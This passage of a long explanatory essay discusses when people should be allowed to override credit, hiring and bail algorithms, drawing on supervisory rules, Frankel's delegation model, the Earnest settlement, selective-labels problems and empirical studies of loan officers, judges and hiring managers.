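The customers followed the bankers' version about as closely when they thought no AI had been involved, so their trust did not seem to come from a belief that a banker and a model together give better advice. Yang and colleagues attributed most of the effect to the emotional reassurance of having a person there, but customers might find a banker's bad advice just as reassuring. For lending, the experiment gives some reason to have a person deliver and explain decisions, and a weaker reason to let that person change them.

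### The same refusal everywhere

If many firms use the same model, an applicant it misjudges has fewer places left to try. Bommasani and colleagues looked for this problem in hiring, using about 4 million applications from more than 3 million people, all screened by pymetrics algorithms for 156 employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten.

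Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% comes to about 20 people. A much larger group of 35,712 people applied to four positions, and 10% of them got no recommendations. If each application had independently had the average 41.8% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate. They found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce, however many positions those people had applied to.

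One cause is that applicants could play the pymetrics games only once every 330 days, so the results of a bad session carried over from one application to the next. Also, 42 of the models served positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies that shared a model might not realize she had only one chance.

Still, the model may have been right about the people who were rejected everywhere. Ten excellent recruiters working separately would also tend to turn down the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. As a comparison, they used 83,000 invented applications that the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had sent to 108 large US companies. In that data, being rejected everywhere was about as common as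 chance would predict. But the economists had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so the companies had few weak candidates to agree on.

The rejected applicants were not shut out completely either. When pymetrics scored a random sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52. Because no one applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers also simulated people applying more widely, but only to positions linked to their own by shared applicants. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

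Overrides could restore some of these opportunities. If managers at ten firms each reversed 5% of rejections, independently and at random, someone the model rejected at all ten would have a 40% chance of at least one reversal. But the managers would have to look at the rejected files, which they are unlikely to do when thousands of people apply. They would also let in weak candidates along with strong ones, because the benefit in this example comes entirely from chance.

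Employers can get the same variety without asking managers to be inconsistent. They could draw lots among applicants just below the cut-off, or use different models. However, Bommasani and colleagues note that models from different companies sometimes reject the same people, especially if the models share training data or other components. Managers may also share a prejudice, and then their overrides would fail the same people everywhere too. A manager who hires someone despite a low score because she has seen him do the work is using soft information, and her reason would be just as good if no other firm used the model.

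## The case for limited exceptions with recorded reasons

Supporters of limited exceptions want a manager who has watched a low-scoring candidate do the job well to be able to override the model, which a ban would prevent. They also want to limit the harm from biased managers, who could use unrestricted overrides to hire their friends.

Economists who study delegation, which means handing a decision to someone whose interests differ from yours, would limit the manager's choices without asking for reasons. Bank supervisors instead ask for reasons, signatures and a count of how the overrides turned out.

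### A required average score

In *Selecting Applicants*, the economist Alex Frankel (2021) looked for the best rule a firm can give a manager who hires from a large pool. The firm and the manager both see each applicant's test score. Only the manager sees the interview and knows how much she likes an applicant for reasons unrelated to the job. She ranks applicants by their expected quality plus this personal bias, while the firm cares only about quality. The firm cannot pay her by results, so it can only limit whom she may choose.

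Frankel's simplest answer is to let the manager hire anyone she likes, as long as the average test score of her hires is high enough. It applies when applicant quality, the errors in the test and interview, and the manager's biases all follow bell curves, and the biases are unrelated to quality.

Suppose a manager has ten jobs to fill and her hires must average 70, so their scores have to add up to at least 700. If she hires two candidates who scored 50, the other eight need 600 points, an average of 75. With three candidates at 50, the other seven must average nearly 79, and with five, the rest must average 90. Each low scorer she hires leaves her less choice in filling the other jobs. She will accept that for a candidate who greatly impressed her in the interview, but probably not for one she only slightly prefers. Head office doesn't need to know why she wanted a low-scoring candidate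 for this limit to work.

A cap on the number of exceptions is crude because it doesn't limit how far below the cutoff a hire can score. If a firm allowed two hires below 70, a hiring manager could choose two people who scored 20.

How high the average should be depends on how far the firm can trust the manager's ratings. Among applicants with the same test score, her ratings vary partly because of what she learned in the interview and partly because of bias. Call these two variances *I* and *B*. If she rates one of these applicants a point above another, the firm should expect a true difference of only *I*/(*I* + *B*) points. That is half a point if the two variances are equal, and a quarter of a point if *B* is three times *I*.

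The share of applicants a hiring manager should accept at test score *T* is Φ(*γT* − *γ*₀), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The steepness *γ* measures how closely hiring follows the test. It rises with her bias and falls as she becomes better informed. The number of jobs only shifts the curve left or right.

The percentages in the table are acceptance rates for applicants whose test score is half a standard deviation below average, at a firm that hires half its applicants. They come from the formulas in a 2019 version of Frankel's paper. The calculation assumes that the test and the interview are equally informative, with errors that vary as much as applicants' true quality does.

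| Manager's bias | Best rule for the firm | Manager's free choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19% |
| As large as her information (*B* = *I*) | 11% | 27% |
| Three times as large (*B* = 3*I*) | 4% | 33% |

A firm doesn't need to limit an unbiased manager's exceptions, because she already chooses as the firm would. A more biased manager wants to accept more low scorers, but the firm should allow her fewer.

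Firms rarely know how biased their managers are. Frankel found that, under some further conditions, the best rule is still to set the same minimum average test score for every manager's hires. Managers with little private information and little bias mostly follow the test and end up above the minimum. The rule limits both well-informed managers and strongly biased ones. Since the firm cannot tell them apart, it restricts some managers who deserve more freedom.

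The proofs assume an unlimited number of applicants, but Frankel also tried pools of 12 to 96 in which the firm hires a third. The minimum average still achieved a large share of the best possible result. It did better than setting a separate acceptance rate for each range of scores, such as 10% for applicants scoring between 25 and 50 and 25% for those between 50 and 75.

### When the average misleads

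The rule works only if the manager's enthusiasm is a sign of quality. Suppose she judges strangers fairly but sometimes interviews a relative, whom she would hire however badly the interview went. Her strongest preferences could then be for some of her worst candidates. Frankel's *Supplement to "Selecting Applicants"* (2021) covers cases like this, in which the firm may do best to make her treat a range of applicants alike and choose among them at random. Most employers would find it easier to ban managers from hiring relatives.

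Lenders have a different difficulty because an average credit score does not reliably show the average risk of default. Suppose the odds of default double with every 40-point drop in the score, and 12% of applicants at 640 default. At 560 about 35% would default, and at 720 about 3%. If a loan officer approves one applicant at 560 and one at 720, their average score is 640 but their average default risk is 19%. A lender would therefore have to set the limit in expected losses instead of points.

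A lender has no fixed number of loans to make. If a loan officer has to maintain the average score of the loans she approves, she could offset a loan to a baker who scored 640 by refusing applicants who scored 655, even though the bank would have made money on them.

A required average also does not control who gets the exceptions. A manager could meet it while giving every exception to people from her own background, and because she would not have to give reasons, an investigator would have little to examine.

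### What bank supervisors require

Large banks may use their own ratings of borrowers to work out how much capital they must hold against losses. A bank that rates its borrowers too generously can hold less capital, so supervisors want to know who can change a rating. Under these capital rules, an override moves a borrower from one risk grade to another. It also affects the lending decision, because banks must use the same ratings when they approve credit.

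The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the international standard in *IRB approach* (2023), a chapter of its rules. The Committee accepts that models avoid some of the idiosyncratic errors people make, but it also regards using limited information mechanically as a source of error. It requires banks to apply enough human judgement to take account of what the model leaves out, and to have written guidance on how to combine that judgement with the model's results.

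In the European Union, Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation turns similar requirements into law. An answer from the European Banking Authority, or EBA (2019), quotes the article in full. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD Estimation, LGD Estimation and the Treatment of Defaulted Exposures* (2017) add the practical detail. (PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.)

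| | Basel standard | EU Article 172(3) | EBA guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Name the staff who approve overrides | Name them, and note who was responsible for each override | Record who made and who approved each override |
| Grounds | Set out the permitted situations where ratings rest on expert judgement; have guidelines for monitoring overrides of models | Document the situations in which judgement may override | Use a preset list of justifications wherever possible |
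| Record | Identify each override | Document each override | Record its size, reason and date |
| Results | Track separately | Analyse, including person by person | Also compare the model's accuracy before and after overrides |
| Cap | None | None | Set a maximum rate for each model |

Tracking results by person is the most demanding of these requirements. It could show that borrowers approved through one officer's overrides repay and another's do not, which an overall figure would hide. But few officers make enough overrides for a lender to judge them quickly. If a lender breaks even when 10% of borrowers default, an officer whose overrides default at a long-run rate of 20% will still appear to break even or better about a fifth of the time, with two or fewer defaults in her first 20.

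The EBA also requires banks to limit how far an override can lower a borrower's estimated risk, but not how far it can raise it. That suits a supervisor who worries about banks failing, but it does little to protect an applicant whose loan officer distrusts her for no good reason. A lender that borrows these rules for its accept-or-reject decisions should also limit overrides that reject applicants the model would accept.

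In the question that prompted the EBA's 2019 answer, a bank described a way to check whether officers adjust too much. Suppose the model gives a group of borrowers a 12% chance of default, officers lower it to 6%, and 9% then default. The officers were right to lower the estimate but went too far. The bank also pointed out that when officers keep giving the same reason for overrides, the model is probably missing something, and including it in a new model can make those overrides unnecessary.

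The EBA replied that banks should generally calculate each grade's default rate after overrides, so an officer's generosity to some borrowers can affect others. If officers move many weak borrowers into a good grade, that grade's default rate rises and everyone in it looks riskier.

US supervisors ask for much less. On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced model-risk guidance dating from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the new guidance. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models at the same time. A US lender with careless override records may now face more risk from consumer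 and anti-discrimination law than from bank supervisors.

### Reason codes, second approvals and caps

A *reason code* is a label from a fixed list that an officer attaches to an override, such as "savings at another bank". Suppose a lender earns 500 on a good loan and loses 4,500 on a default, and its officers approve 120 applicants who scored below the model's cutoff. For 60 of these loans, the officers give savings at another bank as the reason. Four of those borrowers default, so the lender makes 10,000 on the group. For the other 60, the officers give their own judgement as the reason. Eleven of those borrowers default, so the lender loses 25,000.

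Without reason codes, the lender would see a loss of 15,000 and might ban overrides altogether. The codes let it keep the overrides based on savings and stop the others, though it would want data on more than 120 loans before deciding. Better still, it can add savings at other banks to the model.

Of the FDIC's three types of override, informational and policy overrides are easy to label with reason codes. The only label for an intuitional override is "judgement", and if a lender includes that in its list of codes, officers may choose it for everything.

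Some lenders also require a second person to approve each override. The approver can confirm that the savings exist, that the reason is on the list and that nobody involved earns a commission on the loan. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires someone who does not directly benefit from the lending to make or approve ratings of companies, governments and other banks.

The approver is much less able to check soft information, such as how the baker handled her two bad winters. Approvers who insist on documents will reject many of the overrides that draw on what only the officer knows, but if they take the officer's word, the second signature adds little. A reasonable compromise is for the approver to check the facts and the officer's incentives, and for the lender to assess the officer's judgement later, from her results.

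A cap on the override rate serves partly to flag problems, but a high rate can result from either a poor model or undisciplined officers. The UAE's central bank (CBUAE) treats the model as the cause and requires banks to recalibrate or replace one that people override often and by large amounts. The EBA's comparison of accuracy before and after overrides is a better way to identify the cause. If the overrides made the ratings more accurate, the bank should fix the model, and if they made them less accurate, it should restrain the officers.

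### Overrides without records at Earnest

Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, settled a Massachusetts investigation into its lending in 2025. According to the state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which sets out the allegations and the terms, Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the model themselves, on interest rates as well as approvals.

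Earnest's underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no policy on how to weigh them and no established way to record an override. They could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, even if the applicant's model score would have led to a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million.

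The attorney general also alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, which included the underwriters' discretionary choices. A lender that doesn't record overrides may be unable to separate its officers' decisions from its model's. It may then train its next model on both, so an override can affect lending decisions even after the original loan has ended.

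The settlement allows overrides, but Earnest must have controls to keep them within fair-lending law. It must also review its underwriters' judgement-based decisions every year, document all of them and keep the records for at least four years. Employees must be able to report suspected bias in a model to an oversight team without repercussions, so an underwriter who distrusts the model has an alternative to overriding it one applicant at a time.

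### The reasons an applicant receives

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give applicants specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. The regulation's official commentary ties those reasons to the stage at which the applicant failed. If the score caused the refusal, the reasons must come from the facts the model scored. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a person then refused the loan, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If the applicant fell in a middle band, where the score alone doesn't decide the outcome, the reasons must come from both the scored facts and the person's review.

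If the lender rejects the applicant who scored 690 because his employer is about to close, it has to tell him that his employment was the reason. It cannot send him a standard letter about his short credit history just because that cost him the most points. This duty to explain is some check on high-side overrides but not on low-side ones, because an applicant who gets the loan receives no refusal letter. The lender's own log is the only record of who got those exceptions and who did not.

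Earnest's refusal letters were sometimes wrong. Employees who refused an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some relevant reasons, including facts about an applicant's education that the models used. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, employees would pick another reason when the real one was missing. In other cases the software gave no reason for the model's refusal, and an employee had to supply one without being able to see why the model had refused.

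### Reasons invented afterwards

Earnest's employees could give false reasons without meaning to deceive, because the menu had no accurate option. A longer list, with an "other" option that requires an explanation, would solve much of that problem. It would not stop an officer who decides to approve a loan and then looks for a listed reason to justify it. In Frankel's model, the firm can never verify what the manager claims to have learned, so a written reason would be useless and only the limit on her choices protects the firm.

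Real lenders can do a little better, because many reasons also apply to people the officer turned down. Suppose a branch makes 50 low-side overrides, and 40 of them cite ten years or more as a customer. If 180 of the 450 applicants it refused had been customers just as long, then 220 people had the qualifying reason and only 40 got a loan. The code in the file doesn't explain why the officer chose those 40 over the other 180, which may have been because of soft information or favouritism.

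Officers should also record the reason before they learn whether the override went through, and add a prediction, such as a 6% chance of default. An officer can make up a reason for one loan, but her predictions over 100 loans can be checked against the number of borrowers who default. Dawes wanted clinicians to do something similar.

### When a cap blocks a sound exception

Suppose 300 applicants fall below a lender's cut-off, and officers want to approve 65 of them. Twenty-five have a 5% chance of default, and each earns the lender 250 on average. The other 40 have a 20% chance of default, and each loses the lender 500 on average. With no cap on exceptions, the officers approve all 65, and the lender's expected loss is 13,750.

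A 5% cap allows 15 overrides. If officers use them on the safest borrowers, the lender makes 3,750, although ten good applicants miss out. If officers can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones, they will approve a mixture and the lender will lose about 3,200. The cap reduces the damage either way, but it makes overrides profitable only if officers can rank the exceptions by risk.

Ranking is harder when applicants arrive one at a time. A loan officer who has used all her overrides by October has to refuse a sound borrower in November, even if the case is as clear as that of Meehl's professor with the broken leg. The EBA requires a bank that exceeds its maximum to take "adequate measures", but does not require it to block every further override. A lender could also choose not to count overrides based on facts that someone else has verified.

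Another option is to limit the grounds for overrides instead of their number. Better Regulation's *Article 7 Overrides* (2020) reproduces such a rule for managers of money-market funds, which invest in short-term debt. They may override their own credit assessments only in exceptional circumstances, such as stressed markets, and only for an objective reason, and they must record who made the decision. A limit on grounds cannot be used up partway through the year, but it depends on somebody refusing to call ordinary cases exceptional.

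Letting people adjust a model's output slightly may also be enough to get them to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' results on a standardised test, and let them choose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own. More people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and they predicted more accurately as a result. A limit of 2 percentile points on adjustments attracted about as many people as a limit of 10. Costello and colleagues later tried a similar adjustment with working lenders, who used a slider to change a credit model's recommendation.

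The people in the 2018 experiments were free to reject the model, whereas a bank can order its officers to use it. But officers can still get around the model quietly, for example by re-entering an applicant's details until the score clears the cut-off. Letting them override the model openly, within small limits, might make them less inclined to do that, though the experiments did not test this.

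## Why it is hard to tell whether an override was right

If the baker who scored 640 repays her loan, that doesn't show the officer was right to override the model, because most borrowers repay even in groups that lose the lender money. The lender therefore has to judge overrides as a group. It also has to work out what would have happened under the opposite decision, which it usually can't do for applicants it refused.

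### Four groups of applicants

In the earlier example, the lender's model scores 300 of 1,000 applicants below the cut-off. The lender's officers approve 15 of those 300 and refuse 14 of the other 700.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model accepts** | 686 loans, repayment seen | 14 high-side overrides, repayment never seen |
| **Model rejects** | 15 low-side overrides, repayment seen | 285 refusals, repayment never seen |

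A lender that approves 701 of 1,000 applicants finds out whether those 701 repay, but not whether the other 299 would have. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this problem its name.

Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind encountered this difficulty as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. As D'Amour (2025) recalls in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, he could easily check the cases where an officer had made a loan that the AI system would have refused, because the company had the repayment record. When the officer had refused a loan that the system would have made, there was no repayment record to check.

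To compare the officers with the model, the lender can ignore the 285 people both would refuse, because the officers and the model are equally right or wrong about them. Suppose that of the 15 low-side overrides, where officers accepted people the model would refuse, 13 repay and two default. The officers then make 11 more correct decisions than the model. The 14 high-side overrides, where officers refused people the model would accept, could add 14 more if all of those applicants would have defaulted, or take away 14 if all would have repaid. Overall, the overrides changed the number of correct decisions by between −3 and +25, so the lender can't tell whether they helped. D'Amour's general rule is that this range widens in proportion to the share of applicants whom the person refuses and the model would accept.

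### Better than chance and still unprofitable

Suppose a lender's officers make 100 low-side overrides, approving applicants the model would have declined, and 12 of the borrowers default. Loans just above the cut-off default at 10%, which is also the break-even rate. The applicants whom both the model and the officers declined would have defaulted at 25%, but the lender can't see this.

The officers clearly have skill at choosing whom to approve. If they had picked 100 people at random from those they declined, about 25 would have defaulted. At 500 earned on each good loan and 4,500 lost on each default, those random picks would have lost 75,000, while the officers' 100 overrides lose 10,000. Because that is still a loss, the lender should not allow these overrides as they stand. It might do better by letting each officer approve only the half she is surest about, if she can tell which half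 that is.

Whether the officers chose well depends on how many of the declined applicants would have defaulted, which nobody can observe. If 12% would have, the officers did no better than chance. If 8% would have, they did worse than chance, and the cut-off was also too high, since the lender could have made money on the applicants it declined. The overrides lose 10,000 in every case. The lender can therefore tell from its records whether low-side overrides make money, but not whether the officers have any insight. For high-side overrides, it can tell neither from its records.

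Loans just above the cut-off are a fairer comparison for overrides than all approved loans. If overrides default at 12% and all approved loans together default at 3%, the overrides look four times as risky as the model's choices. But the 3% average includes people who scored 800, and the model's own approvals at 650 would also look risky compared with them.

A lender could try to estimate the missing 25% with its model, but it built that model largely on data from people it had accepted. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues simulated a market in which most applicants were bad risks and every outcome was known. A scoring model tested only on accepted applicants seemed to approve loans with a default rate of about 1.4%, but the rate was about 21% when they tested the model on applicants drawn from the whole market.

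Overrides make the estimate harder still. If officers turn down people with court judgments that the model doesn't record, the people accepted at a given score differ from those refused at the same score in a way the lender's data don't show.

### Ways to estimate what nobody saw

The simplest approach is to compare people who override often with people who rarely do, as Hoffman and colleagues did with hiring managers' exception rates. The researcher compares the outcomes of everyone each manager hired, so there is no need to guess how rejected applicants would have done. This can show whether more overriding goes with worse results, but not which overrides were mistakes, and it misleads if the people compared face different conditions. For example, a bank branch in a town where the main employer has closed may have both more overrides and more defaults.

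A researcher can also estimate what the model's choice would have earned. Suppose the model recommends lending 5,000, the officer lends 10,000 and the borrower defaults. The researcher has to decide whether the borrower would also have defaulted on 5,000. Assuming so hides the override's harm in cases where the larger loan caused the default. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu makes this objection to estimates by Chen and colleagues.

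Randomly assigning cases to reviewers gives firmer evidence. Suppose two officers each receive 100 similar applicants, and one approves 90 while the other approves 80. A researcher can take the lenient officer's 90 loans, whose outcomes are all known, and remove the ten that the model rates riskiest. If the strict officer's 80 loans default more often than the remaining 80, she is worse than the model at choosing whom else to refuse. The comparison doesn't cover applicants whom even the lenient officer refused, unless the researcher makes assumptions about them.

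In branch lending, random assignment would send the baker to an officer who has never met her. That officer would lack the soft information that was the best reason to allow the override.

Granting discretion at random avoids this problem. The baker keeps the same officer, but a computer randomly decides whether the officer may override the model on her application. Costello and colleagues ran a similar experiment with lenders. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. Where the model decides alone, the lender makes 700 loans and 50 default. Where officers may override it, the lender makes 690 loans and 40 default. The lender earns 100,000 from the first group and 145,000 from the second, so discretion was worth 45 per application. The lender doesn't have to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid, because a refused application earns nothing in either group. However, the experiment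 measures only the combined effect of all overrides, so a lender that wants to know whether low-side or high-side overrides produced the gain has to grant the two powers separately.

### Judges and bail

Some of the best measurements come from American bail courts, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home before trial. Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and in some places the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A judge with other aims might knowingly release a risky defendant, and a researcher would mistake the choice for a bad prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging. The problem would be worse in hiring, where a manager may accept a slower worker because the worker is good with new staff.

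Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the differences between lenient and strict judges to compare judges' decisions with an algorithm's. In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to a pattern behind these gains. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk, and strict judges jailed additional people from across the risk scale instead of starting with the riskiest.

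Those judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so they were not overriding them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who saw a risk score and could depart from it for any reason. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

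A judge may override because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers wanted to. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest.

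Some of those defendants had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. They repeated this at different risk scores to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at each release rate.

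By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. The people the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released.

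The result depends on the line staying roughly straight beyond the data. The line did not have to be extended far, because many judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups. In a more cautious version that extended it only to the most lenient judge, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also depends on random assignment. When the researchers did not use it and instead assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

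The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money troubles, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Skill seemed to last, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of .64 after allowing for chance. Even so, the estimates for most judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably.

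*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly selected the cases in which a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the tool on its own tended to do worse than the judge. When the judge saw the recommendation, the judge rejected 48% of recommendations for cash bail and imposed it in 11% of the cases where the tool advised against it. These override rates are similar to those in the mid-Atlantic city, although the two studies reached opposite conclusions about the people overriding the tool.

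The results may differ partly because the algorithms had different cut-offs. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. A tool that ranks people well but has too harsh a cut-off will make many mistakes by Ben-Michael and colleagues' count, whereas Angelova and colleagues' method removes the effect of the cut-off. A lender that finds its officers outperforming the model should check whether moving the cut-off would bring the same gain before it credits their judgement.

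*Unequal Uncertainty* cites Angelova and colleagues' study as evidence about lenders' overrides, but the study covers only bail judges. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. An underwriter at head office also works from files, and might well make similar mistakes. But the study is a poor guide to overrides based on what a loan officer has learned about a customer over ten years.

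### What an audit should record

Internal auditors need records of refused applications as much as records of loans. For each application, the lender should keep the score, the model version, that day's cut-off and the terms the model recommended, along with the officer's decision, reason and prediction. It should also record how the case was assigned to that officer. Auditors can compare lenient and strict officers if cases were assigned in rotation, but if the most experienced officer was given the hard cases, the comparison would make her look worse than she is.

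Liu suggests that researchers count the applications that the model approved and a person rejected, by month, officer and risk band. If their share is under 5%, the missing outcomes are a small concern. If it is 20% to 30%, conclusions about who overrides well need a much stronger warning.

Statistical methods can correct only to a limited extent for the missing repayment outcomes of rejected applicants. When the decision-maker sees more than the records contain, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers from the data. An exact answer requires assuming that the records capture every factor that affects both approval and repayment, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A lender can make both assumptions true for a small sample of applicants by approving some of them at random.

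The high-side sample is more useful. Suppose officers refuse 500 applicants a year whom the model would accept. A computer picks one in ten of these applicants to get the loan anyway, but only after an officer has recorded the refusal. If 20% of the 50 borrowers default, the sample costs 25,000, and the lender learns that the other 450 refusals saved it about 225,000. If only 4% default, the sample earns 15,000, and the lender learns that the other refusals cost it about 135,000. Fifty loans are too few to distinguish closer rates, such as a true default rate of 8% from one of 12%.

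Lending to a sample of people whom both the model and the officer would refuse costs more. If 25% of them default, a lender that makes 100 such loans loses 75,000 and learns the true default rate to within about 8 percentage points. That is just precise enough to show that officers whose overrides default at 12% are choosing better than chance. The lender can save money by sampling only applicants just below the cut-off, where most sensible overrides fall, but it then learns nothing about lower scores. Refusing people at random is pointless because a refusal produces no repayment record.

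Borrowers may also end up with a debt they can't pay and a damaged credit record. To limit the harm, a lender can keep the loans small and leave out people who plainly couldn't afford them, but its findings then apply only to the people who remain. Staff who collect payments shouldn't know which loans came from the sample, because they might treat those borrowers differently.

Approving some loans at random can bring enough benefit to justify the expense. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from the online lender Monedo, including a rare sample of loans approved at random. They used the sample to check ways of correcting for missing outcomes, and found that several were worse than no correction. Their best method of evaluating a model, used to decide how many applicants to approve, would have raised profit by about 8%.

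An employer with few jobs to fill can use a cheaper design, based only on the disagreements. When a manager prefers a candidate the test rated yellow over one it rated green, the employer could flip a coin to decide in one out of ten such cases. Over enough vacancies, it would see how both the managers' picks and the higher-rated candidates turned out, and managers would still get the candidate they preferred in 95% of the disputes.

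## What happened when managers hired against the score

The best-known study of managers who hired against a score, published in its final version in 2018 by Hoffman and colleagues, used ordinary personnel records rather than random assignment. The records came from the 15 firms with the green, yellow and red test ratings. After testing began, about 403,000 people applied to these firms, and 445 managers hired about 91,000 of them. The managers were HR staff who generally did not supervise the people they hired, and their firms encouraged them to consider the rating.

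The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Every firm paid for training that lasted from a week to a couple of months, but the median worker left after 99 days and one in six left after only a month. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, which let the researchers estimate that it lengthened stays by just over 25%, even though managers could ignore it.

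### Counting exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues measured exceptions by counting every pair in which a manager hired one applicant while another with a better colour was not hired. For each manager, location and month, they divided that count by the largest number of such pairs possible.

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. She has put the yellow ahead of three unhired greens, which makes three pairs. She could have made at most 19 such pairs, by hiring both reds and a yellow, so her exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. We divide by the maximum so that managers aren't blamed for having few greens to choose from. The average rate at the 15 firms was 22%.

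### Information or bias

A manager might make many exceptions because she learns a lot from interviews, or because she favours people she gets on with or trusts her impressions too much. We can't tell which from her exception rate, but how long her hires stay should help. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more would be better informed, and their hires would stay longer. If their hires leave sooner, bias or mistakes must explain at least some of the exceptions.

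Managers who hired against the score more often made hires who left sooner. The researchers compared managers at the same location who chose from similar pools of applicants. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, her hires stayed about 6% less time, roughly a week on an average stay of 116 days. A firm whose managers all made few exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep workers about 15% longer than one whose managers all made many (the 90th percentile).

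The firms also gained less from the test where managers overruled it more. The test lengthened stays by just over 25% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation above the average.

These comparisons don't prove that the exceptions were the bad hires. A manager with poor judgement might make more exceptions and also choose badly among candidates rated green. Banning exceptions would then recover only part of the loss. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion, particularly for managers who make many exceptions, but warn that limits could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of those who are well informed.

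### Refused offers, weak greens and faster workers

The biggest gap in the records is the lack of data on job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow, the hire appears in the records as an exception, even though she didn't choose to make one. This could make the result misleading in places where greens had better job options and workers tended to leave quickly anyway. The researchers adjusted for local unemployment and repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as hires, which covered 84% of hires. The result held. Some greens in those pools may still have turned down offers, but managers were less likely to have run out of green applicants.

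A manager might also make exceptions because she happened to get a weak batch of greens. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but the firm hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The differences were clearer for reds, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

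So the evidence against hiring reds is stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows. Both comparisons probably overstate how good the passed-over applicants were, because they include only those whom somebody later thought worth hiring, and most were never hired.

There is little evidence that managers were giving up length of stay to get faster workers. The researchers had data on output per hour, which in a call centre would be the number of calls handled, for 62,427 workers at six of the firms, about a quarter of all hires. These workers completed 8.4 tasks an hour on average. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, her hires completed 0.11 fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.08 tasks an hour, or 1%, which would do little to offset a 6% shorter stay.

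The test's colours did not predict output per hour either, so following the test more closely would probably not have made the workforce faster. Output per hour counts only how many tasks workers completed, not how well they did them.

### Screening résumés for software engineers

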